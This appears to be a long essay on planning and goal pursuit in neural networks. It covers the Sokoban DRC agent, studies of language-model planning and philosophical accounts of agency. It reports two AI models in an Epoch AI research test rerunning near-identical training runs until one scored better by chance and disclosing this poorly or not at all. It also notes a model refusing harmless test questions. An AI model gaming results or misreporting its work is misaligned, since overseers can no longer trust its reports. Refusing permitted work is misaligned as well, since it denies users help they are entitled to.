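Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that the DRC agent is an inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective. They regard the numbers in the path channels as similar to estimates of how good each move is. Targets raise these numbers, obstacles lower them, and the agent usually makes the move with the highest number.

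One of their experiments shows the limits of the comparison. They gave the network two unfinished paths for the same box, one 7 squares long and the other 13, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path because the activity arriving along its straight run was stronger. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. So the network normally prefers short routes because they tend to connect first, not because it compares their total lengths.

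Whether this counts as inner optimisation depends on how explicit the objective must be. The network builds candidate routes, discards bad ones and chooses between rivals, which meets the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set. But nobody has found a score for a whole plan in the network. It works towards getting boxes onto targets, which is also what training rewarded. One such network is little evidence that training generally favours inner search.

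The account of the mechanism is also incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain what makes the network switch from one box to another or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route. They did find the same main parts in four more DRC networks they trained from different random starting weights.

### A general procedure or a specific skill?

The agent can plan for boards well outside its training. Bush and colleagues found connected routes on boards with six boxes, and even on boards with no agent to carry out the plan. Larger boards required a change to the network, because its final stage accepts only a 10 by 10 grid. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with a small readout of the next move and left the rest of the network unchanged. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than 10 squares, and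 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that fit the original size.

It failed in a revealing way on zigzag levels, which are long but straightforward. The network solved them up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much thinking time it had. The later study found that activity fades as a path grows, because training had made the kernels only strong enough for a small board. By multiplying the weights of the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, the researchers got the network to solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a different level at 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows 1.4 leaving the plan stuck in a loop.)

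This can be read as evidence of a general procedure with specific content. The network works from both ends of a problem, drops blocked paths and chooses between the rest, which is a standard search method for many problems. It applies this method to layouts that were not in its training data, and strengthening the existing kernels was enough to make it work on a board with 16 times the area. The training method applies even more widely. Guez and colleagues trained the same design on mazes, a puzzle with keys and locked boxes, and several video games, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man.

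The case for calling it a specific skill is that the network does not separate its search procedure from its knowledge of Sokoban. Users of the General Problem Solver gave it a table of actions and could replace that table without changing the search. In the DRC agent, the kernels that encode where a pushed box will land also do the searching. If each push moved a box two squares, they would extend every path wrongly, and someone would have to retrain or edit them. Bush and colleagues call the result a "domain-specific planning algorithm" and note that Sokoban suits it unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious places to start from. The network's board-shaped memory also helps. When Guez and colleagues replaced it with one that had no spatial layout, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99%.

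The second view fits the trained network better. The network can reason through new Sokoban levels rather than just recall stored answers, but a bigger board or an extra box is still the same kind of problem. These experiments changed the layout of the levels but kept the rule for moving a box. A stronger test would change that rule, keep the weights fixed, and see whether extra thinking time helped. Given how the kernels work, the network would probably keep planning as if the old rule still applied.

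## General ability from the narrow task of predicting text

The Sokoban network plans well, but only in Sokoban, which is roughly what one would expect of a system trained on a single puzzle. Language models don't fit this pattern. The first stage of their training scores them only on how well they predict the next token, yet one model can translate a letter and prove a theorem. They are the strongest case that a narrow method can produce general reasoning. The argument has four premises:

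1. Predicting the next token is a narrow objective.
2. Predicting varied text well takes skills from many fields, so training builds those skills.
3. Some of these skills are procedures that work on new problems, and not just stored answers.
4. The abilities of current models come from this training.

### A narrow objective with broad data

Next-token prediction is narrow in that one formula scores every answer, but the text determines what a model has to learn. A model needs arithmetic to continue "36+59=" and geography to continue "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Prediction is therefore more like a format for posing tasks than a single task such as winning at chess. The same method applied only to records of chess games would presumably produce a chess program, so much of the breadth comes from the data. Users of the General Problem Solver had to formalise each problem by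 hand, whereas language models learn from problems that millions of people have already put into words, often with the solutions.

The claim that current abilities come from prediction is the weakest of the four premises. After training models to predict text, developers train them further with reinforcement learning, so nobody can credit a proof from a 2026 model to prediction alone. If this later training matters a great deal, the argument becomes the different, though still remarkable, claim that several narrow objectives in succession produced general reasoning.

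There is a little evidence about what prediction contributes by itself. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a version trained further to follow instructions. On programming tasks that the instruction-trained version could solve, they looked for places where the model prepares for a later token. The base model also prepared ahead, but did so less effectively and failed more of those tasks. Further training seems to have refined an ability that was already there. This is one small model, though, and the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds to a large one.

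### What models could do in late 2026

Suppose a company knows the cost of every possible cable link between a group of towns. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds it without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms had come extremely close to this speed, but reaching it had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

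On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs, which have computer-checked versions, show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

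Nobody had written these answers down, so the models cannot have looked them up. It is less clear that the answers show general reasoning as defined here, which requires solving new *kinds* of problem, because developers train these models heavily on mathematics. But mathematics is much broader than Sokoban. Each new problem can bring its own objects and rules, and a model that settles questions specialists could not is doing far more than applying one fixed procedure to a new layout.

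Models have done worse at research with less definite questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of refining a trained language model, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. It compared their results with those of a recent method developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

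Adjusted for slower training, Sol's gain was 15% of the human method's, and it apparently came from copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed this poorly or not at all in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still didn't match its results, so they had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

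This was a single research task, and the two models were older than the one behind the spanning tree algorithm. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, did tasks from Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for its employees. Simon's account of ill-structured problems may explain some of the contrast. The spanning tree problem is stated exactly, and a proposed proof either works or doesn't, whereas a researcher looking for a better training technique has to decide what to try and then judge from noisy experiments whether it helped.

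### Simple questions and consistency

Models that prove theorems also make elementary mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, where each family tests the same skill with different names or layouts. Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

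$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 5/15, or 33%, on that question. The score for a family is the product of its four question scores, so if the model always answers the other three questions correctly, it scores 33% for the family, although 23 of its 24 answers are right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the family score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on single tries to 63.0% on the family score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

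The models usually had the skill that a family of questions tested. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. Different models tended to fail on the same question, so these failures were often not random. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version and rarely failed on the other three. This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings of different sizes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what the question had changed. But most errors (73%) came from misreading pictures, and these reflect the models' vision more than their reasoning.

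People make mistakes on these questions too. Individuals got 90.8% right on the original question of each family, below the best models' single-try scores, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could answer. They compared people with models only on single tries, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. Occasional failure therefore doesn't rule out general reasoning, but it shows that a model can have a skill without applying it everywhere it is needed.

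Reasoning at length before answering helps greatly with some tasks. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. Much of a current model's reasoning thus takes place across many tokens of intermediate text rather than in one forward pass.

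### Steps that a model reuses

Most of the evidence from inside models about stored answers and general procedures comes from older and smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela, they used a second network, called a transcoder, to approximate the model with simpler features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then strengthened or suppressed features in the original model to test how it reached an answer.

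When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed its answer to "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked through an intermediate step, although it also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Addition provides better evidence of generality. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. It was active for 36 + 59, but also when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Swapping in the feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. So the model had learned this step once and used it in very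 different settings, whereas the Sokoban network's kernels are tied to one way of moving boxes.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those it captured a small part of what the model was doing.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, as a model that produces one token at a time could do.

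Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". The features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as the "like" that introduces a comparison with a starving rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some features.

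### Two conditions for hidden planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a stricter test. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) A successful probe is not enough for them, because it could easily predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and has no need to plan. They set two conditions for an internal representation of a future word or concept:

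- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This example meets only the first condition, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

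Hanna and Ameisen's main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already have some information about the word after it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were good at producing "a" where it was right. The two smallest always chose "a", the middle two sometimes managed "an", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Smaller models could fail even when they had the answer. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

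In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen switched off such planning features in cases that a model got right, and multiplied them by five in cases that it got wrong. Switching them off hurt performance on "an", and strengthening them improved it greatly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features didn't help. Performance on "a" almost never changed, probably because a model can produce the more common article by default.

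A simpler explanation than planning is that the "accountant" features happen to raise the probability of "an" directly, rather than through intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so the intermediate features do matter. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they also found planning. The evidence for planning is therefore good, but the planning extends only a word or so ahead.

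The results were weaker for couplets. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. It typically wrote most of the second line without much planning. Near the end, it used attention to retrieve the sound of the first line's last word, which guided its choice of rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that sound and strengthened another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the condition for forward planning.

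To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines that models had written under this intervention. They then steered a model towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words had been chosen to lead up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more easily after these lines than after the original ones, but it did about equally well with both. The intervention had changed the earlier words without making the rhyme easier to reach. A small minority of couplets showed some planning over short distances, such as when a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

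Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning grows with scale but is piecemeal. A model seems to learn it separately for each task, depending on the model's capacity, the task's difficulty and how much planning would reduce the training loss. In each case, features for a later word activate features that prepare for it, but the mechanism for choosing "an" does not also compose couplets, so the model is some way from having a general planner it could apply to any task.

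### Replications on open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude, so several groups have repeated the rhyme experiment on models whose weights are public. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and inserted one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from almost nothing to 46% when the feature was inserted at one position and stayed flat when it was inserted at any other.

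This looks like the result for Claude, but the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Jacopin reported in a July 2026 correction that intervening at the line break had no effect in these models. The experiment therefore replicates the sharp effect at a single position, but not the finding that a model chooses its rhyme before it writes the line.

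Nainani and colleagues reached a similar result with the original line about the carrot. Gemma-2-2B ended its reply with "a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The model did plan in some programming tasks. When writing code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma after the list's name because it was going to specify that element later with a "1". Suppressing the feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

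Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, disagree that such planning is patchy. Using a simpler method, they added a vector to a model's activity at the end of the preceding line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They saw the effect in models with as few as 1 billion parameters and call the mechanism universal. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change, but counted this as planning only if the changes made the rhyme easier to reach.

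Training on text may put little pressure on models to plan, because each prediction starts from the real text, whatever the model predicted earlier. If it wrongly predicts "a", it is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake affects only one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model often has to continue from its own words, could create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this. The open models in these studies are also far less capable than the ones that produced November's proofs, so their inconsistent planning is weak evidence about how those models reason.

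## What it takes to have a goal

A network that plans a route for a box or a rhyme for a couplet could be said to have a goal in several different senses. In the weakest sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour serves an objective that someone supplied. For example, the designers of the taxi program reward it for delivering passengers, and after training it delivers them. Almost any working machine has a goal in this sense, so we learn little about a machine from knowing that it has one.

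Having a goal of its own could also mean that the system has learned to pursue something other than the objective it was given. Suppose a program is trained to drive passengers wherever they want to go, but every passenger during training happens to want the station. The program might learn to drive to the station instead. If it then took a passenger who wanted the hospital to the station, finding its way around a closed road to get there, it would have a goal of its own in this sense.

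A much stronger claim is that the system sets or revises its own goals. The taxi program would do this if it stopped making deliveries and started exploring the grid without further training to do so. Only a system like this should be called "self-directed". A taxi program that keeps heading for the station because training happened to give it that goal has gone wrong, but it isn't self-directed.

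Choosing subgoals and acting without a prompt are easy to confuse with self-direction, but both are weaker abilities. The General Problem Solver chose its own subgoals in 1957, but only to reach a goal that its user had typed in. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts a system as minimally autonomous if it can start acting by itself, as a program playing a video game does and ChatGPT does not. Such a program could run unprompted for years without changing its goal.

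Philosophers have given two main kinds of account of what it is to pursue a goal. One is based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has goals, and the other on how the system came to behave as it does.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the first kind of answer in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, an opponent would trace the electrical signals through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent would follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the opponent would assume that the computer has certain information and wants to win, and then work out the most rational move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the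 time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the other two stances.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) uses this method of prediction, the intentional stance, to define beliefs and desires. On this definition, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations, and there is nothing more to having them. The predictions need not be exact. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen legal moves are worth considering, so the intentional stance can rule out most moves even when it cannot predict which one a player will choose.

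One objection is that everything will pass this test. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so the belief and desire add no predictive power.

On Dennett's view, having goals is a matter of degree, and he accepts the thermostat as an extreme, degenerate case. "It will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough" is a useful prediction, at least for someone who doesn't know how thermostats work. But the thermostat's "beliefs" are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel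 from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do without a redesign, and more reason to say that its internal states concern the temperature of this room.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical mechanism covers exactly those cases. Saying "it wants food" therefore describes a pattern that a mechanical description would leave out. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

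Others object that Dennett's definition makes agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, shares some of this concern and suggests asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Dennett's own answer is that people may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss something real unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

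This is a good answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's mind. But it means two systems with the same behaviour must have the same goals, regardless of how they work inside or how they came to behave that way.

### Goals as products of learning

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, thought that the origin of behaviour was essential. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain his account with a rat that learns to press a lever when a light is on, because pressing it then brings food. The light puts the rat's brain into a state that moves its paw. Dretske calls this chain of events the triggering cause of the behaviour. The structuring cause explains why the state has this effect. The state indicates that the light is on, and pressing the lever in the light has brought food. Because what the state indicates helps explain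 why it controls the paw, Dretske considers the state a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

Butlin condenses the account into three conditions. An output of a system is an action if:

1. some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment;
2. the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state;
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

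A thermostat meets the first condition, because its metal strip bends with the temperature. But the strip controls the boiler because an engineer connected them, not because the thermostat learned anything. Learning might matter because, as Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, an agent must control the mechanism behind its actions, and it gains that control by learning, as its designers give it up. In Räz's example, a program defends a line against an attacker that shows an arrow before each move. The program has to learn what the arrows mean from the rewards it receives for blocking attacks.

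Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because the image classifier AlexNet meets all three. Some pattern of activity in the network is correlated with pictures of pandas. Training leads this pattern to produce the label "panda", and does so because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet, like a heart, performs a function without seeming to pursue anything.

This argument depends on the intuition that AlexNet is not an agent, which a follower of Dretske could reject. But Butlin identifies a difference that could justify the intuition. He proposes that the learning process must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. Information about how the system's outputs change its later inputs must influence learning, and the function of learning must be to increase some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet's training contains no such information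 because it treats each picture separately.

Reinforcement learning methods meet this condition in several ways. Q-learning passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions. R-Max learns one table of which state is likely to follow each action and another of the reward in each state. It then adds up the expected rewards for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best sequence. Monte Carlo control plays many episodes to the end, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, and shifts towards the actions with the highest averages. These averages depend on where each action leads, although the method keeps no record of that.

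For Butlin, this is also the difference between having a function and having a goal. The function of hearts is to pump blood because natural selection preserved them for doing so, and training can likewise give a function to part of a network. Goals belong to whole systems, because it is the whole system that produces a sequence of outputs and deals with the results. Butlin intends this only as a minimum, and it doesn't describe what a person has in mind when trying to achieve something.

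Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search forward using a model of their environment, as R-Max does, can act for reasons. As Dung reports the argument, these systems represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung replies that this amounts only to calculating which action has the best expected outcome. He thinks that acting for reasons requires beliefs and perhaps also the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them.

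Much of this dispute is about how much the word "reasons" implies, but forward search makes a practical difference. If someone changes an entry in R-Max's table of rewards, its next choice can reflect the change. Q-learning would have to update its estimates one action at a time, working back from the change.

Some philosophers would include this difference in the definition of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the consequences of possible actions as the essential property of an agent. DQN, the Atari program, would not qualify because it has no such model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) accepts that programs like DQN just look up an action in their policy, but compares this to fast, automatic human thinking, which people do not usually regard as ruling out intent.

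### Eight test cases

The table applies each of the three main accounts to eight systems. The bandit learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns which one pays best. The chess planner is a hand-written minimax program. The supervised copy learns to imitate a reinforcement learner from a record of what that learner did in each state. The text predictor is a language model trained only on next-token prediction.

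| System | Dennett: do goals predict it well? | Dretske: did it learn to act on what its internal states indicate? | Butlin: was its learning sensitive to instrumental value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | No, its function is enough | No, it did not learn | No |
| Thermostat | Barely | No, an engineer connected it | No |
| AlexNet | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bandit learner | Barely | Doubtful | No |
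| Hand-coded chess planner | Yes | No, it did not learn | No |
| Supervised copy | Yes, if the original does | Yes | No |
| Text predictor | Doubtful | Yes | No |

Butlin discusses all eight cases. Dennett discusses hearts, thermostats and chess computers. Most of the other entries in the first two columns apply an account to systems its author did not discuss.

DQN is the only system that clearly passes all three tests. The accounts differ most on the chess planner. It was Dennett's original example of a system with goals, but Butlin excludes it because its programmers supplied both the rules of the game and the method for applying them, so it has learned nothing. This is rather odd, because the planner examines the consequences of each move and DQN does not. *Agency as a functional kind* might well reverse both verdicts, because its definition requires a model of outcomes and does not mention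 learning.

The bandit learner learns from rewards, but choosing one slot machine doesn't change which machines are available next, so it never has to choose an action because of what it makes possible later. It is a doubtful case on Dretske's account because its situation is always the same, so its choices have nothing in the environment to respond to.

Dung would say that the text predictor passes Dennett's test, because attributing the goal of accurate prediction is the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex language model will do. However, Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it does not continuously seek or maintain any state. A text predictor does not obviously do so either. The design stance, on which the predictor outputs likely text because its makers built it to, may be enough to account for the behavior of both the predictor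 and AlexNet.

Butlin does not count the text predictor as an agent because its guesses during training never affect the text it sees next. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input. Choosing a word to prepare for later ones would then be useful, but training did not reward the model for doing so. Butlin allows that such a model might learn to consider which words could follow the next one, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with rhymes. He would still not count this as agency if its only purpose was to predict the next word better.

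This verdict does not apply to current chat models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. When the reward depends on a whole answer and the model bases each word on those it has already written, the training seems to meet Butlin's condition. Butlin also imagines a chatbot that chooses each reply by using a text predictor to forecast how the user would respond to each option, then evaluating the resulting conversations. The chatbot could act for the sake of later results even though the predictor inside it did not.

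### Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network is hard to classify because it resembles both DQN and the supervised copy. It learns to match the tree search's move probabilities one position at a time, and this comparison doesn't involve the next position. The supervised copy learns the same way, and Butlin excludes it because instrumental value shaped only its training data.

The same is true of Leela's policy, but the network helps produce its own training data. If the network starts to give a certain sacrifice a higher probability, more games may include that sacrifice, and their results shape the targets that later searches produce for the policy. Whether the sacrifice leads to wins therefore affects how much probability the network later gives it.

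The whole program, including the search and the training loop, easily meets Butlin's condition. Its designers supplied the rules, as they did for the chess planner, but it learned how to judge positions from the results of its own games. The policy network alone meets the condition only if "the learning process" means the entire loop rather than each adjustment of the weights. That reading seems better, because Butlin holds that an output is an action if the right kind of process led to it, and a process that generates its own examples is incomplete without the part that generates them. Because only the origin matters, the network would still qualify after training ended and its weights stopped changing.

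This implies, strangely, that two identical networks could differ in whether they have goals. Suppose someone saved all the positions and search results from Leela's training and used them to train a second network from the same starting weights. The two networks could end up with exactly the same weights. But the first would be an agent, while the second would be a supervised copy with no goals, because it never influenced the games it learned from.

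Even if Leela's policy network has a goal, that goal is to win at chess, the objective its designers gave it. This argument doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own, let alone that it can choose one.

### Why should history matter?

Many people will find it hard to believe that two identical networks could differ in whether they have goals. Butlin accepts an even stranger conclusion about a thought experiment from the philosophical literature, in which a perfect replica of an adult human forms by chance in a swamp. He thinks the replica would not be an agent at first, even though it would walk home and make dinner as the original would.

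What a thing is for often depends on its past. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters, which also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If a drinks company in Panama then chooses the machine because it accepts that coin, the same response becomes correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. For Dennett, whether the response is correct depends on how best to interpret the machine, and he thinks the same of people.

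Butlin also argues that if having a goal depended on reasoning at the moment of choice, it would be hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much of it. But the two produce their outputs for very different reasons, which lie in their training.

Dennett reports another difficulty that Jerry Fodor raised for accounts based on learning. Dretske's account requires a point at which the learning period ends and a state's meaning becomes fixed, and Fodor questioned whether anything marks that point. Butlin avoids drawing such a line by treating agency as something a system gains gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

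A system's history helps settle what counts as success or failure for it, but is much less useful for predicting what it will do next. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one using minimax and the other looking up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. Given the new rules, minimax still plays perfectly, while the table keeps producing the moves that suited the old rules and loses.

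The programs work differently, and this determines how they behave in the new game. Neither needs to have learned anything, so Butlin's condition would exclude both. A system's training helps predict how it will act in new conditions because it is evidence about the system's internal workings, but two systems with identical workings will act alike whatever their histories.

### Can a supplied goal belong to the system?

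DQN tries to raise the score in Atari games because its designers made the score its reward. One might therefore say that the goal is theirs and DQN is only their tool. People make the same point about the chess computer, whose programmers gave it the aim of beating its opponent.

Dennett questions whether a machine built to serve someone else must lack real goals, using a story about someone who wants to see the 25th century. The traveller will spend the next 400 years asleep in a capsule, and builds a robot to carry the capsule and keep it safe until 2401. Because the traveller cannot give it instructions, the robot must find energy, avoid dangers, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may take a century or turn out to be mistakes. Dennett argues that if the robot still has no real goals because it exists only to serve the traveller, then people have none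 either, because they are what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines", built by natural selection to preserve their genes.

Dennett admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the robot's engineer had a purpose in mind and natural selection has none. One could argue from this difference that the robot's goal is not its own in the way that a human's is, but a designer's intention is not enough to show that a goal cannot belong to the system. Parents also pass on goals deliberately, and a child whose parents taught her to love music still loves it herself.

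Dretske took a middle position. He thought a machine could acquire states with a meaning of their own by learning from its surroundings, but could not be built with them. His view fits a robot that discovers for itself which places are dangerous. It is less clear what the view implies for DQN, which learned how to raise the score but was given the score as its aim by its designers.

This dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because a system can have a goal without having a goal *of its own*. On Butlin's account, DQN has a goal, but it is the one it was given. Dennett's robot can likewise pursue century-long projects without being self-directed, as long as they all serve to protect the capsule. Dennett suggests that another robot might persuade it to put some other mission first. If that happened, it would become self-directed.

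## Measuring goal pursuit from behaviour and causes

Philosophical definitions of a goal leave many cases doubtful, because they do not specify how well a goal must predict a system's behaviour or how flexibly the system must pursue it. Since 2018 several groups of researchers, many of them at DeepMind, have tried to replace case-by-case judgement with calculation. Two of their proposals build on Dennett's intentional stance and measure how well goals predict behaviour. Another tests whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

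### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of what a system does. A device follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". An agent chooses outputs that serve some goal. An observer works out how probable the system's behaviour would be under each explanation and then applies Bayes' rule. If the observer starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely, the result is

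$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that an agent would behave this way, averaged over the goals it might have, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the probability that a device would behave this way, averaged over the rules it might follow.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can react only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong step at each move.

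On one path, the triangle goes to the magenta balloon as fast as possible. An agent would take exactly this path with a probability of about 1 in 82,000, and a device with a probability of about 1 in 77 million. Both probabilities are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely. Their ratio is about 940 to 1, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 940/941, or 99.9%.

The method classified running in circles and turning at every wall as the behaviour of devices. It still classified a triangle as an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because few devices would get there at all. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then went to another, the method classified it as an agent only after the researchers allowed for changes of goal.

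The method can also favour the agent explanation for a network that only reacts to its input. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without search. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

Whether a system looks like an agent depends on which goals and rules the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues chose the four balloons by hand, so a triangle that was trying to reach an empty corner might not have looked like an agent. Their agents also make mistakes at random, whereas a weak chess player repeats the same kinds of mistake while obviously trying to win.

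### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. It criticises the earlier method using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A measure based only on behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent with the goal of stopping the water, because it does this perfectly. But the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it doesn't meet the definition.

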